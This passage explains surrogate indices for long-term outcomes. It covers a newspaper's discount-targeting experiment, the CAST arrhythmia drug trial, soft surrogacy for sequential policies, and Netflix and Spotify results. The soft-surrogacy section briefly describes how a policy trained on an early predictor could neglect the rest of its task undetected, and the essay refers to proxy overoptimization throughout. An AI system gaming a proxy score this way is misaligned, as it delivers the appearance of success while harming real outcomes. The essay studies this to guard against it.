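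*Comparability* requires early signs and later revenue to have the same relationship in the experiment as in the old records. Yang and colleagues describe how an offer could change that relationship. Perhaps only devoted subscribers normally read a certain section, so reading it predicts years of payments. An offer that sends casual readers there raises their predicted revenue without making them devoted. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) summarizes the two conditions. The link between short-term and long-term outcomes has to be the same in treated and untreated groups (surrogacy), and the same in short and long experiments (comparability).

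Yang and colleagues prove that if all three assumptions hold, every policy's average index equals its average true revenue. The index can therefore be overoptimized only if an assumption fails or there is too little data.

Choosing the right offer requires less than this, because the index only has to get the *sign* of each comparison right. If a discount would really gain $5 from a subscriber and the index predicts a gain of $20, the $15 error does no harm, because the subscriber should get the discount either way. If the discount would really lose $3 and the index predicts a gain of $2, the newspaper loses $3 by offering it. With two options, the loss from a wrong choice is never larger than the prediction error that caused it.

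There is also a formula for how large the error can be when surrogacy fails. The average effect may be off by up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}\,(1-R^2_{Y|S})(1-R^2_{A|S})},$$

where the two R² values are the shares of variation in revenue and in the offers that the early signs explain. Suppose revenue has a standard deviation of $200, half the subscribers get the discount, and the early signs explain 95% of the variation in revenue but nothing about who got the discount. The limit is then $89 per subscriber, more than twice the gain that Yang and colleagues projected from their first experiment. Even a very accurate predictor can't rule out a serious error this way, so the check against real revenue matters.

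### Turning predictions into a rule

To learn the rule, Yang and colleagues first gave each subscriber a score for each offer a:

$$\hat\mu_a(X)+\frac{\tilde Y-\hat\mu_a(X)}{\pi(a\mid X)}\,\mathbf 1\{A=a\}$$

Here $\hat\mu_a$ is a model's guess at the index for such a subscriber under offer a, and π is the known chance of getting that offer. The second term corrects the guess only for people who got the offer. Suppose the guess is $300 when the right average is $320, and one subscriber in ten got the discount. The nine who didn't get it score 300, and the one who did scores 300 + 20/0.1 = 500. The average is 320, so the randomization has removed the model's error, but any error in the index itself remains.

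A classifier then learned which subscribers should get the discount, and the resulting rule would have given it to 21% of them. For the second experiment, Yang and colleagues added randomness by resampling the data many times, learning a rule from each sample, and setting each subscriber's chance of an offer according to the share of rules that would have given them one. Five of the six offers were new, so each chosen subscriber got one of the six at random.

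### Observed revenue and projected revenue

By February 2020, the newspaper had 18 months of actual revenue data from the first experiment. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 18-month revenue as the goal. They learned one policy from the index and another from actual revenue, then evaluated both using actual revenue.

| Result | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Index policy compared with true-revenue policy, 18 months | −$8 per subscriber (95% interval −$24 to $5) | Observed revenue |
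| Gain over no discounts, first experiment, 3 years | $40 per subscriber ($10 to $75), $1.7 million in total | Projected by the index |
| Gain over no discounts, second experiment, 3 years | $30 per subscriber ($12 to $50), $2.8 million in total | Projected by the index |

The index policy did about as well as the one learned from actual long-term revenue, using six months of data instead of 18. Versions that used two to five months of early data also beat giving no discounts. The one-month version didn't, probably because the discount was still running and nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price.

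Policies trained directly on short-term revenue, measured over one to six months, did not detectably beat giving no discounts. A discount lowers revenue immediately and raises it later, so a short window includes most of the cost and little of the benefit.

The abstract's claim of a "net-positive revenue impact in the range of $4-5 million" is a forecast that adds the two projections, made before anyone had observed three-year revenue. The projections also describe policies that the newspaper never applied to those subscribers. The $1.7 million is what the learned rule would earn if it covered everyone in the first experiment, where 806 people got a discount on other grounds. The discounts the newspaper did give in that experiment had a mostly negative observed effect on revenue at 18 months. This doesn't contradict the projection, because the rule is meant to choose better recipients.

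Checking at 18 months is also an easier test than checking at three years, because six months of revenue make up a third of the 18-month total but only a sixth of the three-year total. The check ended just before the pandemic, which records from 2015 to 2018 could not have reflected.

### Why the loss was small

The explanation that best fits the scaling experiments is that the policy had only a few possible actions. A policy choosing between two offers can diverge from random choice by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, and one choosing among seven options (six offers or none) by at most 1.95 nats, about as much as best-of-18. With the illustrative constants used earlier for Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, the true score is still rising at that distance. The optimizer's curse is also milder with few options. At a standard error of $10, the highest-scoring of two equally good offers would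 be overestimated by $5.60 on average, and the highest-scoring of seven by $13.50. The newspaper's staff had also designed every offer, so the policy couldn't invent one that made people click on articles.

The classifier searched a huge number of possible rules, so it could have fit chance patterns in the data from 806 treated people. Yang and colleagues therefore estimated the rules' value on a fifth of the subscribers, whom they had held out of training.

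Randomized data helped in a narrower way. Every subscriber had some chance of getting the discount, so the rule never depended on an action missing from the records, the problem that made learners trained on fixed robot logs fail. But good data from the starting policy doesn't protect against strong optimization. Gao and colleagues' predictors were trained on such data, and the true score still fell. The newspaper also didn't randomize the early signs. It built the index from ordinary historical records, where traits such as wealth or free time may affect both reading and payments.

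Continued exploration can't explain the result, because the 18-month comparison used only the first experiment. Exploration helps in later rounds, as refitting does under delay. One warning from it is that the same eight-week discount seemed to have different effects in the two experiments, which Yang and colleagues attributed to a changing environment. Another possible reason is that the 2018 discount applied automatically, while subscribers in 2019 had to click a button in the email to claim it.

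Another possible explanation is that the test was too weak to detect a moderate loss. The interval extends to a loss of $24 per subscriber, or about $1.1 million across 45,000 people. The two policies agreed on 72% of subscribers, but two rules that picked people at random would agree on 67% if both treated about 21% of subscribers, as the three-year rule did. The policy learned from true revenue is also an unreliable benchmark, since it learned from the same 806 discounts. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a paper from a workshop of 26 experts on online experiments, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) cite the newspaper's result as encouraging but add that the comparison "had low power". Eckles is an author of both that paper and the newspaper study.

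The Globe case supports only the modest claim that choosing among a few offers using a predictor with six months of evidence did no large, detectable damage. Yang and colleagues compared the average effect on treated subscribers as estimated by the index and by true revenue, and the two agreed after the first month. They don't report the optimized policy's predicted 18-month gain alongside its real one, so readers can't calculate the gap that the earlier experiments measured.

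### Drugs that improved the warning sign

Having few actions doesn't help if the action breaks the link between sign and outcome. The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers are a risk factor for sudden death in heart attack survivors. Several drugs suppress these beats, and doctors hoped this would save lives.

The investigators first gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs to try to suppress the extra beats, according to their *Preliminary report* (1989). They suppressed the beats in 1,727 patients and randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Lane and Tinker (2017) recount in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk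 Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* that a later part found similar results for the third drug, moricizine.

The doctors did hardly any optimization. They chose among three drugs for each patient, which is less selection than best-of-16. A predictor fitted to untreated patients could have been perfectly accurate and still have rated the drugs as lifesaving.

One proposed reason is that the drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. A dangerous rhythm can start when the signal travels round a loop of damaged tissue and excites it again. This requires the loop to be longer than the stretch of tissue that is still recovering, which is the signal's speed multiplied by the recovery time. At 0.5 metres per second and a recovery time of a quarter of a second, that stretch is 12.5 cm, and a loop of 8 cm is safe because the signal runs into tissue that can't respond yet.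 If a drug halves the speed, the stretch shrinks to about 6 cm and the same loop can keep a signal circling. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

The drug then reduces the number of extra beats but makes each remaining one more dangerous, and the early sign captures only the reduction. The surrogacy assumption behind the surrogate index fails, because two patients with equally few extra beats have different chances of dying if only one takes the drug. This is a causal Goodhart effect, and a larger sample of untreated patients would not have revealed it.

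Knowing how a drug worked also did not guarantee that it would help patients. The drug d-sotalol lengthens the heart's recovery time, which in theory should stop a circling signal. Investigators ended a trial of it early because 5.0% of patients on the drug died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

The newspaper's discount differed from the heart trial mainly because its likely harm showed up in the early measurements. The obvious danger was that subscribers would leave when the price went back up, and Yang and colleagues measured revenue and reading for four months after that. Their one-month index had a smaller version of the heart trial's problem, because it ended before the price rose and so couldn't include any cancellations that followed.

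*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist that cites the arrhythmia drugs as an example, recommends that investigators who rely on an early sign comment on whether their trial is large and long enough to capture harms.

### Policies that keep acting after the signs are in

A discount ends after eight weeks, but an agent that runs a buying desk keeps making decisions after the early signs are measured, and those decisions also affect the outcome. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) shows why this makes the surrogacy assumption so demanding. Two policies can pass through exactly the same situations until the last step, where one earns 100 and the other earns nothing. Their early signs are identical, so no predictor can tell them apart before the end.

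For a policy that keeps acting, ordinary surrogacy would require that, after the same first h steps, *every* possible policy has the same expected future reward. That is almost never true. Nam and colleagues ask for less, and compare only the new policy $\pi_e$ with the old one $\pi_b$ that produced the records:

$$E_{\pi_e}\!\left[\sum_{t\ge h} r_t \,\Big|\, \tau_{0:h}\right]=E_{\pi_b}\!\left[\sum_{t\ge h} r_t \,\Big|\, \tau_{0:h}\right]$$

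Here $\tau_{0:h}$ is everything that happened in the first h steps and r is the reward at each step. They call this *soft surrogacy*. The new policy may act differently after step h, as long as the same early history leads to the same expected future reward under both policies. The old policy must also have produced every kind of early history that the new one does.

Suppose half of patients are recovering within five days on an old treatment, and 70% are on a new drug. With the old treatment, recovering patients have an average outcome of 10 and the others 2, so it has a value of 6. The predicted value of the new drug is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. This is right if recovering patients keep getting treatment that works as well as before. If the new regimen stops treatment on day six and recovering patients average only 4, the prediction is still 7.6 but the true value is 3.4.

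On simulators of HIV and sepsis treatment, Nam and colleagues could tell from the first 10% of the time steps whether a new policy would outperform the old one, even where soft surrogacy didn't strictly hold. This kind of prediction is useful for evaluating a policy that is already fixed. Training a policy against it would be riskier, because nothing the policy does in the remaining 90% of the task changes its predicted score. The policy could neglect that part of the task, and training would not correct this.

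Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change to a website has the same difficulty, because the change keeps affecting users after the experiment ends.

### Later results from online platforms

Streaming and social media companies have since tested early signs on a much larger scale than the newspaper did, mostly with favourable results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared an index based on 14 days of data with directly measured 63-day effects in 200 Netflix experiments. The statistical conclusions matched about 95% of the time. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also passed at 63 days, and they made up 65% of all the changes that passed at 63 days. No change with a favourable index result turned out to be significantly harmful.

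The 95% agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, and a rule that always answered "no effect" would have agreed with the results 79% of the time. The reported shares are also slightly inconsistent. The index found no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, so the two methods must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases, more than the 5% that 95% agreement implies. The tests also covered only changes that engineers had already proposed, and no algorithm searched for changes that scored well on the index.

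Spotify came closer to that with a system that recommends new podcast shows by their predicted engagement over 60 days, described in *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025). The system learns from the full histories of older shows and updates its estimate for a new show every day as listeners come back or don't. It also tracks how uncertain each estimate is and keeps trying shows that might turn out well. In an A/B test, it did significantly better than a version without the daily updates, and Spotify now uses the idea in production. Each day, measured engagement replaces part of the forecast, so if the system overrates a show, the mistake should become visible well before day 60.

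*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a related approach, which trains a recommender on earlier behaviour that predicts whether users return. Long online A/B tests showed gains in engagement and retention. According to the paper, a fixed early predictor can become outdated as users' interests change.

The experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that effects seldom reverse between the short and the long run. They attributed some of the public concern to reversals making better stories. But the exceptions are concentrated among changes an optimizer would be likely to make, such as those involving content quality, pricing or aggressive monetization. Facebook switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more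 posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users.

One participant described how a company's own optimization could cause such a failure. A team might find that day-7 engagement predicts day-60 engagement, then raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days.
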